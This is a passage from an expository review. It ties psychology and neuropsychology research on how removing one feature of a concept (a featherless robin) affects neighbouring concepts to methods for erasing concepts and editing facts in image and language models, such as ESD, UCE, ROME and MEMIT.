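The model also predicted variability about as well as it predicted mutability, so we can't tell from its fit whether dependence or commonness makes a feature hard to remove. To test dependence on its own, Sloman and colleagues invented diseases with three symptoms each. In one version, the first symptom caused the second, which caused the third. Students rated how easy it was to imagine a patient without one of the symptoms on a nine-point scale. The rating was 3.3 when the first symptom was missing and 5.9 when the last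 was missing. The difference was about the same when the description said only that one symptom depended on another, and slightly smaller when it said that the symptoms followed one another in time. It was not significant when the description gave no connection between the symptoms.

Love found the same kind of asymmetry in familiar concepts. Students read a sentence such as "The robin can fly" for three seconds and then rated how hard it was to imagine the robin without wings. Features were harder to remove after students read about something that depended on them, with an average rating of 7.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.5 after an unrelated feature. Reading that the robin has wings, however, would not make it harder to imagine the robin unable to fly, and the averages for such pairs were 5.2 and 5.1.

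Love also timed people as they imagined robins, apples, cucumbers and pine trees without a given feature. They took 5.2 seconds on average for the least mutable features and 4.4 for the most mutable. Their times did not differ significantly when they only had to confirm that the object had the feature, so the extra time does not seem to come from reading or recalling the feature. Love's explanation is that people also have to adjust the features that depend on the missing one. Someone who imagines a robin without wings, for example, also has to stop assuming that it can fly. This second change is still within the concept of a robin, so it is neither relational nor collateral change in a neighbouring concept.

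### Common features and central features

Many typical features are also ones that much else about an object depends on, so typicality and dependence are hard to separate. Medin and Shoben (1988) separated them in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* by using pairs of objects that share a property but depend on it to different degrees. Most people think of both bananas and boomerangs as always curved. Students rated the extent to which a straight one would still belong to its category, on a scale from 0 to 10, and gave the banana 3.8 and the boomerang 1.1. A square cantaloupe scored 2.4 and a square basketball 0.2.

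Medin and Shoben analysed only pairs in which at least 20 of 24 other students had estimated the frequency of both altered objects at 0 or 1 in 100. In 14 of the 15 pairs, more students preferred the object that Medin and Shoben had expected the change to affect less. In one pair, which involved adding a feature, students judged a flying ostrich to be a better example of an ostrich than a flying whale was of a whale, although neither animal flies. Medin and Shoben point out that a whale would need wings, a much slimmer body and some means of propulsion to fly, whereas an ostrich might need only a shorter neck and legs.

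Sloman and colleagues tested dependence against frequency. They told 29 students about a people whose young men could have a tattoo, a scar or a cheek piercing, then described 24 of these men. In one version, nobody could receive the scar without first having the tattoo, while the piercing was unrelated to either. Sixteen men had the unrelated mark and fifteen had the mark that another depended on, but students judged the second mark to be more common, at 57 percent against 44. They also considered a man without it less similar to an ideal example.

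Beliefs about dependence can therefore distort people's estimates of how common a feature is. This may explain some of the correlation between mutability and variability in the first study. However, there was no significant difference between the mark that depended on another and the mark it depended on. The experiment shows that connections between features matter, but provides less clear evidence about their direction.

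Dependence between features seems to matter very little for some concepts. In *Determinants of Feature Centrality in Clinicians' Concepts of Mental Disorders*, Ahn, Levin and Marsh (2005) asked 35 psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers to list the features of major depression and of dysthymia, a chronic form of depression. The clinicians rated how hard it was to imagine a typical patient without each feature, estimated how many patients had it, and drew the connections between features.

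For major depression, the difficulty of imagining a patient without a feature correlated at 0.74 with the feature's prevalence but at only 0.20 with its causal importance in the clinicians' drawings. For dysthymia, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.17. According to the drawings, disturbed sleep had some of the greatest effects on other features of depression, yet the clinicians found a patient without it fairly easy to imagine (42 on a scale where 100 was very difficult). Hopelessness had much less effect on other features but scored 70.

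Ahn and colleagues suggest that clinicians have less confidence in their theories of mental disorders than most people have in their understanding of chairs. The result may also have been weaker because clinicians rated only features they had thought of themselves, which probably left out many unimportant ones, and because each diagnosis may cover several subtypes with different causes.

Ahn and colleagues add that dependence can run in both directions when people reason about a missing feature. If someone believes that all animals born to cats, and only those animals, look like cats, then an animal that does not look like a cat cannot have been born to one. Removing the effect (looking like a cat) therefore also removes the cause (being born to one). Dependence is thus most useful for predicting the results of an edit when people have a definite idea of how an object works. Otherwise, prevalence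 may be the better guide.

### Imagining and naming

People can easily imagine a brown animal that is otherwise just like a polar bear, but they may hesitate to call it a polar bear. Whiteness matters to the name even though little else about the animal depends on it. *Distinguishing Name Centrality From Conceptual Centrality* (Ahn and Sloman, 1997) makes the same point about a four-door sedan. With two doors, it would still have an engine, seats and everything else people expect of a car, but it would not be a four-door sedan.

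Ahn and Sloman propose that a feature's importance for naming a category is proportional to its category validity, while its importance for imagining an object is proportional to how much depends on it. These two kinds of importance should differ most in narrow categories. For example, two kinds of sedan work in much the same way, so people tell them apart by features that little else depends on.

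To test this, Ahn and Sloman asked 17 students about one feature of each of nine narrow categories and nine broader ones, such as redness for cardinals and wings for birds. On nine-point scales, the average difficulty of imagining the object without the feature was 2.8 for the narrow categories and 4.3 for the broader ones. The feature's importance to the name was similar, at 5.4 and 5.9. Ahn and Sloman had chosen the features to bring out this contrast, so the experiment shows that the difficulty of imagining can change without a similar change in importance to the name, but not how often this happens. In the study of 41 features, the two mostly went together.

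Removing a robin's red breast would leave most of its other features unchanged but take away much of what distinguishes it from a sparrow, so the two would become more alike. Removing its feathers, which sparrows also have, would make the two less alike and would probably change more of the robin's other features.

### When one change brings others with it

Most of these ratings measure how hard a feature is to remove, but not which other features would change. Medin and Shoben came closer by replacing one property with another. They asked 25 students to rate how typical various combinations were, such as a wooden spoon as an example of a large spoon. Small metal spoons (7.4) and large wooden ones (7.1) were rated more typical than large metal spoons (4.7) and small wooden ones (2.4). Changing a spoon from metal to wood therefore changes the size people expect it to be. For 19 of the 20 nouns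 in the experiment, the ratings conflicted with the assumption that changing one property leaves the others unchanged.

Such links can differ between concepts. Larger animals generally live longer, for example, but larger dogs tend to have shorter lives. Medin and Shoben doubt that anyone could store all these links, and suggest that people work many of them out when needed by recalling examples.

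Kemp's *Inductive reasoning about chimeric creatures* supports a different explanation, that people explicitly represent how features are related. Kemp asked people to reason about animals with pairs of features they had never seen together. A winged robin without feathers would be such an animal. Memories of ordinary birds may not help people much in imagining it, but knowing what feathers do for a wing would help a great deal.

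A second removal can also have a different effect from the first. *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts* (Hampton, Storms and colleagues, 2009) tested this by replacing up to three features of a thing with those of a similar kind. In one experiment, 375 students read about animals and plants found on an island after a nuclear accident. A creature might look and behave like a crab, have eyes with a structure typical of crabs, and produce young that looked like crabs. Any of these features could instead come from a lobster. Another 320 students read about artifacts that mixed, for example, the appearance, original purpose and current use of a tie and a scarf.

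When an animal or plant's appearance, inner biology and offspring all matched the category, students accepted it as a member 96 percent of the time. When only the offspring were wrong, acceptance fell to 51 percent. When the appearance and inner biology were already wrong, changing the offspring too lowered acceptance only from 30 to 12 percent. Hampton and colleagues converted the percentages to a scale that corrects for crowding near 0 and 100. On this scale, changing the offspring had an effect of 1.7 when the other two features were intact and 0.7 when both were wrong.

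For artifacts, by contrast, each feature contributed about the same amount whatever the others were, although appearance was a partial exception. Changing an object's current use, for example, had an effect of 1.9 when the other features were intact and 1.7 when they had already changed. Hampton and colleagues suggest that people expect an animal's features to have a common biological cause, so the first wrong feature makes them doubt that the animal belongs to the kind. People see less connection between what a tie looks like and what its owner uses it for. The finding fits the evidence that the features of living things form tighter clusters than those of artifacts.

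The two patterns affect a neighbouring category differently. Hampton and colleagues added the probabilities that students would accept a hybrid as each of its two kinds. For animals and plants, the sum was 0.85 when only the appearance came from the other kind, 0.81 when only the offspring did, and almost exactly 1 when only the inner biology did. The sums below 1 mean that many hybrids counted as neither kind. For artifacts, the sums ranged from 0.95 to 1.09, and an object could sometimes count as both. An animal that takes on a feature of a neighbouring kind may therefore stop counting as its own kind without counting as the other, while an altered tie can more easily count as a scarf.

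### From the robin to the sparrow

All of these tasks measure what people imagine or judge at a particular moment. They do not permanently remove a feature from anyone's concept of a robin, and most concern changes within a single concept. None measured whether people thought differently about sparrows afterwards.

Changes within the robin can still increase the relational change to other birds. In the earlier example of five birds, a robin without feathers lowered the sparrow's family resemblance score from 10 to 9. If people also conclude that this robin cannot fly, the sparrow's score drops to 8, because it now shares both feathers and flight with one fewer bird. The eagle also loses 2 points, while the ostrich and the penguin lose only 1. A calculation that removes only the robin's feathers would therefore underestimate the effect on other birds.

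Collateral change would require people to alter their beliefs about the sparrow itself. Hadjichristidis, Stevenson and Sloman (1999), in *Centrality and Property Induction*, studied when people extend a feature from one animal to another. In one example, 24 participants learned that many of a squirrel's bodily functions depended on one enzyme and only a few on another. They then estimated how likely mice were to have each enzyme.

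For very similar animals, the average estimates were 75 percent for the feature that much depended on and 55 percent for the other. For less similar animals within the same broad group, the estimates were 53 and 47 percent, a smaller gap that was not quite significant. The gap disappeared for dissimilar animals from different groups. Hadjichristidis and colleagues conclude that people extend a central feature when they think the two animals work in similar ways. *Feature centrality and property induction* (2004) reports four more studies that support this conclusion, for artifacts as well as natural kinds.

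Like the earlier studies of induction, these experiments used unfamiliar features. If people treat the loss of a familiar feature in the same way, the features that are hardest to remove from the concept of a robin are also the ones they would most readily infer that sparrows lack. Learning that robins have no wings would then be more likely to change the concept of a sparrow than learning that robins do not chirp.

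## What happens to neighbouring concepts when brain damage removes features?

People with semantic dementia lose knowledge such as the fact that robins have wings, while people who only imagine a wingless robin keep it. The disease gradually destroys tissue in the front and lower parts of the temporal lobes, usually on both sides of the brain. According to *An update on semantic dementia* (2016), a clinical review, patients can repeat a word such as "violin" or "caterpillar" without having any idea what it means. They also do badly on tests of colours, sounds and the use of objects, so the problem is not confined to words. Their speech stays fluent, and they remember events fairly well.

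The disease damages the concepts of robin, sparrow and ostrich together, so no neighbouring concept is left intact for comparison. But the errors follow a pattern. Patients lose some features much sooner than others, and they begin to attribute the features of one thing to similar things.

### A duck with four legs

Patients' names for things tend to become more general over time. *A duck with four legs* (Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2003) cites an earlier study in which the answer for a duck changed over 18 months from "duck" to "swan", then "bird" and finally "animal".

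Bozeat and colleagues asked six patients to draw 64 animals, fruits and artifacts from their names, because a naming error does not show which features a patient has lost. Eight healthy people drew the same things, and a feature counted as expected if at least six of them included it. The patients' drawings contained 53 percent of the expected features on average, compared with 95 percent for the healthy group. Poor drawing skills cannot explain the gap, because most patients copied a complicated abstract figure about as well as healthy people do.

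The missing features were mainly those that distinguish a thing from others of its kind. Artifacts became simpler and more like boxes. Animals also lost distinctive features, but some gained incorrect ones, such as two extra legs on a duck.

To count these additions, the researchers tested three more patients, with mild, moderate and severe impairments. Each patient copied pictures in plain view, copied them from memory after counting to 15, and drew the same things from their names. The patients left out distinctive features most often and widely shared ones, such as animals' eyes, least often. They were most likely to add widely shared features where they did not belong, and least likely to add distinctive ones.

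The patients made few errors with the picture in front of them. After a delay of about ten seconds, they added wrong features about as often as when they were given only a name. Ordinary forgetting does not seem to be the cause, because they copied abstract shapes from memory within the normal range, although at the bottom of it for the most complex shapes. The patients seem to have filled gaps in their memory of a particular animal with what they still knew about animals in general.

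Three patients is a small sample, but a later study of 19 found the same tendency. *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* (2024) includes a series of duck drawings by one patient. The first has a beak, two legs and perhaps a suggestion of wings, while those from a year later onwards have four legs and a squarish body. If editing the concept of a dog had given the duck four legs, that would count as collateral change.

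### When visual features disappear

Other kinds of brain damage can be more selective. *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (Farah and McClelland, 1991) describes JBR, a patient who had recovered from a brain infection. JBR could identify 90 percent of pictured artifacts but only 6 percent of living things, and could explain what a briefcase was for but not what a parrot was.

One explanation is that people know living things mainly by how they look and artifacts more by what they are for. Damage to visual knowledge would then affect living things more. If so, patients like JBR should still know what animals do, but many have trouble with that too. One such patient identified only 58 percent of animals from spoken descriptions like "the farm animal that bellows and supplies us with milk."

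Farah and McClelland used a small neural network to test whether losing visual features alone could cause both problems. The network had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning. Of the meaning units, 60 represented visual features and 20 represented functional ones, a ratio based on dictionary definitions in which students had underlined words about appearance or function. The network learned ten living things and ten artifacts. On average, each living thing used about 16 visual and 2 functional units, and each artifact used about 9 visual and 7 functional units.

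The researchers then destroyed random visual units but no functional units. They measured how often the network matched names and pictures correctly. They also measured how close the activity of its functional units was to the correct pattern, on a scale where the undamaged network scored 1.

| Visual units destroyed | Correct matches, living things | Correct matches, artifacts | Functional knowledge, living things | Functional knowledge, artifacts |
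|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 98% | 97% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 40% | 86% | 91% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 60% | 70% | 88% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 22% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 5% | 73% | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Functional knowledge declined even though the functional units were intact, because each unit depends on activity from other units to reach its correct level. A living thing's functional features are too few to sustain one another once most of its visual features are gone, which Farah and McClelland describe as a lack of "critical mass". When they destroyed 99 percent of the functional units instead, the network still matched every living thing correctly, but its score for artifacts fell to 73 percent. Four variants of the network, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units, showed the same general pattern.

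This simulation is closer to removing many features from every concept than to removing one feature from one concept. It is also weak evidence about close neighbours, because the researchers generated the twenty patterns at random, without making any two animals as similar as a robin and a sparrow. But it shows how losing some features of a concept can weaken others that do not obviously depend on them. A network that has lost most of a robin's appearance might also lose the information that robins eat worms, whereas someone who imagines a robin with a brown breast still knows this. Losing a single feature should have a much smaller effect, since destroying a fifth of the visual units lowered functional knowledge of living things by only 0.08.

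### Do correlated features protect one another?

Mutual support should matter most for features that usually occur together. In the type of network that McRae and colleagues used to model word meaning, a bird's wings and beak can help restore its missing feathers. A feature that usually occurs with many others should therefore survive light damage. Heavy damage destroys those other features too, so they may all be lost together.

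In *Category-Specific Semantic Deficits in Focal and Widespread Brain Damage*, Devlin, Gonnerman, Andersen and colleagues (1998) applied this idea to a network that stored different types of features in different areas but had no separate areas for categories. They simulated damage to one area and the patchy, widespread damage of Alzheimer's disease. The effects of the damage depended mainly on how correlated features were distributed among the categories.

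Living things have more correlated features than artifacts, so on this account widespread damage should affect artifacts first, one feature at a time, and living things later but more suddenly. Gonnerman, Andersen and colleagues (1997) had already used this reasoning to explain why some people with Alzheimer's disease have more trouble with living things and others with artifacts. They attributed the difference to how far the damage had progressed.

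The psychologists Lorraine Tyler and Helen Moss also based their account on correlated features but predicted the opposite order. An animal shares most of its correlated features, such as having eyes and legs, with many other animals. These may survive, but they cannot distinguish a zebra from a horse. Telling the two apart requires distinctive features, such as stripes, which have few correlated features to support them. The distinctive features of artifacts are more likely to support one another, as a saw's teeth and its use for cutting wood do.

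Greer, van Casteren and colleagues, including Tyler and Moss, tested this account in *The Emergence of Semantic Categories from Distributed Featural Representations* (2001). Their network had 368 input units, one for each feature, connected through 50 middle units to 368 output units. It learned to reproduce 96 invented concepts, half animals and half artifacts. The researchers trained ten copies and damaged each five times, cutting random connections in steps of 10 percent. After each step, they checked which features the network still produced and which concept its output most resembled.

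Shared features survived better than distinctive ones when the network had lost between 20 and 80 percent of its connections. It identified animals less accurately than artifacts until about 80 percent were gone, but did slightly worse on artifacts at 90 percent. In the early stages of damage, it mistook animals only for others of the same category, such as one bird for another. Its errors with artifacts were more scattered.

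The order in which animals and artifacts failed depended partly on the training data and the scoring. In feature lists written by people, 20 percent of the correlated feature pairs for artifacts linked two distinctive features, compared with 12 percent for living things. The network's training data exaggerated this difference to 36 and 3 percent. The scoring always treated the closest concept as the network's answer. When Greer and colleagues instead counted outputs too far from every concept as "don't know", one cutoff produced a clearer switch from worse performance on animals to worse performance on artifacts. With a stricter cutoff, the network did worse on artifacts throughout.

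### Why damaged concepts become more typical

Neither order of loss explains why a patient would add legs to a duck. In *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004) offer an explanation based on a network in which a layer of semantic units connected visual units for an object's appearance with verbal units for its name and description. As the network learned 48 objects, it developed its own patterns of activity across the semantic units, and similar objects acquired similar patterns. No semantic unit stood for a particular feature.

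To simulate semantic dementia, the researchers removed random connections from the network and compared its naming errors with those of 15 patients tested over 57 sessions. Removing 10 to 35 percent of the connections reproduced the patients' range of accuracy. As the damage increased, both the network and the patients at first gave more wrong names from the same broad group, such as "dog" for a pig. With severe damage, they made fewer of these errors and more often gave no answer. Neither often confused an animal with an artifact.

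This happens because the network's connections pull a rough pattern towards one it has learned. The patterns for a zebra and a horse are similar, and the network needs the stripes to distinguish them. If damage shifts the zebra's pattern slightly, the network may stop producing stripes. The remaining features fit a horse, so the connections pull the pattern further towards the horse's. Features that most animals share are less likely to be lost because the network produces them from a much wider range of patterns.

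The process that could restore a robin's missing feathers can therefore also give a duck four legs. The connections favour whatever features are usual among similar things, even for a thing that never had them. This suggests that atypical neighbours are more likely to be changed than typical ones. A sparrow already has most of the usual features of a bird and would change little, whereas an ostrich might gain the ability to fly.

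The network also reproduced the main errors in the drawings by the three patients with mild, moderate and severe impairments. It omitted distinctive features and added shared ones. Unlike the patients, however, it left out a larger proportion of features for artifacts than for animals. Rogers and colleagues suspect this happened because they gave the artifacts in the network too many distinctive features.

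Concepts can be neighbours in such a network without being closely related biologically. The network's patterns for fruit were closer to its patterns for artifacts than to those for animals, partly because fruit and simple artifacts look alike. Rogers and colleagues therefore predicted that patients would have trouble recognising fruit as living things, although patients usually retain broad distinctions longer than narrow ones. When patients sorted pictures, the most severely affected did no better than chance at separating fruit from man-made objects. The same patients made almost no mistakes when the choices were fruit or vegetables, land animals, and creatures of the air.

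### Where the accounts disagree about living things

In Farah and McClelland's account, whether knowledge of living things or artifacts is impaired more depends on whether the damage affects visual or functional features. The other accounts don't require the damage to be in different places, but their predictions differ. Devlin and colleagues' account implies that widespread damage impairs knowledge of artifacts first, while damage in Greer and colleagues' simulation mostly impaired knowledge of animals first.

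Rogers and colleagues instead predicted different kinds of error for animals and artifacts. Animals have many similar neighbours, so a damaged pattern can easily end up at the wrong animal. Artifacts are more spread out, so a damaged pattern is more likely to produce no answer. The patients' naming errors followed this prediction, with relatively more wrong names for animals and more missing answers for artifacts.

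The drawings also suggest that shared features matter more than whether something is alive. In Bozeat and colleagues' study, patients wrongly added more features to drawings of animals than to drawings of artifacts, because animals have more shared features to add. The difference disappeared when the analysis accounted for how widely each feature was shared.

Evidence from patients does not settle whether knowledge of living things or knowledge of artifacts fails first. Rogers and colleagues report that people with semantic dementia typically keep neither kind better than the other, but Greer and colleagues point to some patients who have more trouble with living things early in the disease.

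### From random damage to a deliberate edit

Someone who edits a model can choose what to change, check the sparrow afterwards and try again, whereas random damage destroys connections regardless of which concepts depend on them. Random damage also tends to remove distinctive features before widely shared ones, which is the wrong order for the robin edit. Feathers are among the most widely shared features of birds, so a robin would probably lose its red breast long before its feathers. By the time it lost its feathers, it would probably also be hard to distinguish from other birds.

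Patients differ from edited models in other ways too. The least impaired of the six patients in the first drawing study practised vocabulary every day, which may have kept some test scores high. Patients may also guess when they are unsure, so a patient who draws a duck with four legs may not firmly believe that ducks have four. The simulations avoid these problems, but their networks learned only 20 to 96 concepts, far fewer than a present-day image or language model.

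The simulations are still relevant because their networks store knowledge as *distributed representations*, in which each concept is a pattern across many units and the same connections help to produce many patterns. Present-day models also share parameters between concepts, so a change made for the robin can affect other birds. The four-legged duck suggests that these side effects can include gaining features as well as losing them. A test that checks only whether other birds still have feathers would miss a gained feature, such as flight in penguins.

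## How do editing methods remove a concept or change a property in a model?

An editor decides in advance what should change and what should stay, which doesn't happen with brain damage. Some editing methods retrain an image model until it stops drawing a concept. Others directly calculate new weights for the layers through which a prompt affects a picture, or for the layers that hold facts in a language model. A third group leaves the weights alone and alters the signals inside the model while it runs. Nearly all of these methods erase whole concepts or replace facts, so an editor would have to adapt them to remove only the feathers from a model's concept of a robin.

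### Training an image model to steer away

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which many later methods build on. ESD retrains part of an image model using only the name of the unwanted concept and no new pictures.

A diffusion model predicts the noise in an unfinished picture so that it can remove it. The prediction for the prompt "robin" differs from the prediction with no prompt, and this difference steers the picture towards a robin. ESD trains the model to steer the other way. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, is:

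‖ new(*x*, robin) − ( old(*x*) − *η* [ old(*x*, robin) − old(*x*) ] ) ‖²

Here *x* is the unfinished picture, and new(*x*, robin) is the noise that the model being trained predicts for the prompt "robin". The two "old" predictions come from a frozen copy of the original model, with and without the prompt. The square brackets contain the difference that the word "robin" makes, and *η* sets how far the target moves in the opposite direction. The double bars measure the distance between the new prediction and this target.

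Suppose one number in the frozen copy's prediction is 3 without a prompt and 5 with "robin". At *η* = 1, the goal for that number is 1. At *η* = 0, the goal would be 3, so "robin" would have the same effect as an empty prompt.

This loss has no term for sparrows. Gandikota and colleagues limited side effects by choosing which layers to train. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, where the words of the prompt influence the picture. They recommended it for things users ask for by name, such as an artist's style. They recommended ESD-u, which changes the other layers, for content such as nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

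*CRCE* (2025) describes ESD's neglect of related concepts as a key limitation. Many later methods add a term to the loss that penalises any change in the model's predictions for a list of other concepts, which the editor has to choose. In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) list things that often appear alongside the target, such as people for nudity, or fresh water for a fish called the tench. Their method finds the words that best match pictures of the target and discards those that are too close to the target or unrelated to it. Another 2026 method, TRUST, trains only the neurons associated with the target, according to Wang and colleagues.

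Some newer image models use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (how the picture should change next) rather than noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD that works on velocities, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure in these models as maximising a reward.

To remove only the feathers, an editor could keep "robin" as the prompt but steer away from "feathers". The goal would then be old(*x*, robin) − *η* [ old(*x*, feathers) − old(*x*) ]. The loss would also need terms to keep sparrows and the rest of the robin unchanged. But the word "feathers" might also steer the picture towards wings and beaks, since these usually appear together, so steering away from it could remove them too.

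### How far one edit moves a neighbour

ESD's side effects are hard to calculate because training changes many weights in many small steps. Side effects are much easier to calculate when the edit changes a single *linear layer*. A linear layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers *k*, by a table of weights *W* to produce the output *Wk*. The input that represents a subject is called its *key*.

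Suppose an editor wants the output for the robin's key, *k*ᵣ, to change by an amount *d*. The edit is a table of changes, Δ, to add to *W*, and it must satisfy Δ*k*ᵣ = *d*. Many tables do. The smallest, measured by the sum of the squared changes to the weights, is:

Δ = *d* *k*ᵣᵀ / ‖*k*ᵣ‖²

The raised T turns the key from a column into a row, so that multiplying it by another key gives a single number. Any other solution equals this one plus changes that have no effect on the robin's key and only make the edit larger. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same solution in a form that covers several targets at once.

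When the edited layer receives the sparrow's key, *k*ₛ, its output changes by:

Δ*k*ₛ = *d* × (*k*ᵣ · *k*ₛ) / ‖*k*ᵣ‖²

**With equal-length keys and no protection, the smallest edit changes a neighbour's output by the target's change times the cosine of the angle between their keys.** The cosine is 1 if the keys point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the keys differ in length, the multiplier is the cosine times the length of the neighbour's key divided by the length of the target's.

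For example, suppose one output of the layer represents feathers and has the weights 5 and 0. The robin's key is (2, 1) and the sparrow's is (2, −1), so the output is 10 for both. The keys have the same length and a cosine of 0.6. The smallest edit that lowers the robin's output to 0 changes the weights to 1 and −2. This also lowers the sparrow's output to 4, a loss of 6, which is 0.6 times the robin's loss of 10.

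The fraction depends on the keys of the two birds, not on which feature the editor removes. Whether the editor changes the red of the robin's breast or its feathers, 60 percent of the change would carry over to the sparrow. This figure applies only to one layer's output. Later layers can weaken or amplify the change, so the model would not necessarily draw sparrows with 60 percent fewer feathers.

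### Calculating new weights for an image model

Each cross-attention layer in an image model contains two linear layers that receive the prompt as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent its words. One helps determine which parts of the picture a word affects, and the other determines what the word contributes there. An embedding serves as the key in the calculation above.

Orgad and colleagues edited these layers to make roses blue. Their method, TIME, changed the weights so that "roses" produced nearly the same output as "blue roses", while penalising the total change to the weights. For a single embedding, this penalty reduces the changes to the target and the neighbour in the same proportion, so the cosine result still holds. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues warned that using TIME to make doctors female might also make teachers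 female.

They replaced the general penalty with a list of concepts to protect. Their method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), finds the weights *W* that minimise:

Σ ‖*Wc* − *v*\*‖² over the edit set + Σ ‖*Wc* − *W*ₒₗ𝒹 *c*‖² over the preserve set

Here *c* is a concept's embedding and *v*\* is the new output the editor wants for it. The first sum measures how far the edited concepts are from their new outputs, and the second measures how far the protected concepts have moved from their old outputs. A formula gives the best weights directly, so UCE needs no training and takes less than a minute.

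The choice of *v*\* determines the kind of edit. To erase the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, UCE sets *v*\* to the original output for "art". To suppress nudity, it uses the output for an empty prompt. To change the mix of people the model draws as doctors, it adds adjustable amounts of attributes such as "white" or "asian" to "doctor", generates pictures, and corrects the amounts until the proportions are about right.

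For the robin, an editor could set *v*\* to the original output for "a bald robin" and put sparrows and ostriches in the preserve set. UCE is well suited to this edit because it takes the concept, its new property and the neighbours as separate inputs. However, UCE only penalises changes to the preserve set, so the edit with the lowest total loss can still damage the sparrow concept somewhat.

*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this compromise by restricting the edit to the *null space* of the protected concepts, the set of changes that have no effect on their outputs. In the example with two weights, such an edit can leave the sparrow's output unchanged but still alter the output for a concept that is not on the protected list, such as a teapot with the key (0, −2).

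| Edit | Weights | Robin's feathers | Sparrow's feathers | Teapot's feathers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Smallest edit | 1 and −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Smallest edit that protects the sparrow | 2.5 and −5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Protecting the sparrow makes the teapot as feathery as the sparrow. Adding the teapot to the list of protected concepts would not help, because no pair of weights can meet all three requirements. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, but Li and colleagues describe the same difficulty. Each independent concept on the list removes one direction in which to edit, so a long enough list makes any edit impossible.

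Their solution is to protect only the concepts most at risk. They calculate the edit without protection, measure how much it would change each concept's output, and protect those it would change more than average. For a single target and equal-length keys, the cosine result gives the same ranking, except that keys pointing the opposite way also count as at risk.

Other recent methods spread an edit across layers or stop successive edits from interfering with each other. Chen and colleagues edit the early text-processing layers first and work towards cross-attention, so that the later layers need smaller changes. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) handles requests that arrive one after another. If an editor replaces one celebrity after another with "a person", each edit can also disturb what the model draws for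 "a person", and the disturbances add up. The method keeps the output for the shared replacement fixed. When it detects interference, it also steers the new edit away from the main directions in which earlier edits changed the outputs.

### Rewriting a fact in a language model

Language models also have linear layers, and Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited one to change single facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where to edit, they scrambled a subject's name inside the model, restored the original signal at one point at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. The results pointed to the network's middle layers, at the last part of the subject's name. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), then changes a fact in three steps. In their example, the edited model places the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris.

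ROME first finds the key by putting short random texts in front of "Space Needle", recording the signal that enters the chosen layer at the end of the name, and averaging the results.

Next, ROME searches for a new output, *v*\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is. The search penalizes changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

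The last step changes the weights so that the key produces the new output:

Δ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The first bracket is the change the editor wants, called *d* above. The rest determines how much of that change other subjects receive. *C* is the *covariance* term, which summarises the keys the layer receives from a sample of Wikipedia text. Its inverse, *C*⁻¹, makes the edit rely less on directions that many keys share and more on directions that distinguish the edited subject. Without *C*, the formula would give the smallest edit again.

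Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what this means for a neighbour with the key *k*ₙ. Its output changes by *d* multiplied by:

(*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₙ) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

This is the earlier fraction after *C* has rescaled the keys. If *C* were computed only from the robin's and sparrow's keys, the fraction would drop from 0.6 to 0 and the edit would leave the sparrow's feathers unchanged. But a real model represents more things than a layer has independent directions (*superposition*), so some keys must overlap even after rescaling.

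*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. MEMIT minimises the total squared error over the new facts and the model's existing ones, rather than requiring an exact new output for one key. Its update is Δ = *RK*ᵀ(*C* + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹, where *K* holds the keys of the new facts and *R* holds the changes they need. *C* here also includes a weight that sets how strongly MEMIT protects old facts. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) showed that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective and differ mainly in whether the new output must be exact.

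Neither method has a separate key for each property of a subject. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* that the key comes from the subject's name alone, and they found that the keys for two facts about one subject have a cosine similarity close to 1. An edit to the robin's feathers would therefore use almost the same key as an edit to its eggs, and only the new output could limit the change to the feathers. ROME's penalty protects the model's answer to what kind of thing a robin is, but not its answers about the robin's beak or eggs, so an editor would have to add penalties for those.

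ROME also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "the Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from the fact that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle. A model edited to describe robins as featherless might therefore still list them among animals with feathers. An editor could use MEMIT to change the fact in both directions, and to restate that sparrows have feathers, in a single calculation.

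*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced the null-space restriction for language models that Li and colleagues later adapted to images. *CaseEdit* (2025) applies it to commonsense knowledge, which is more like knowing about robins than knowing where a tower is. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, address a different source of side effects. After an edit, other parts of the model can give too much weight to the edited subject when its name appears, and so repeat the new answer where it does not belong. Their method adds a penalty for this shift in weight while it searches for the new output.

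### Changing the signal while the model runs

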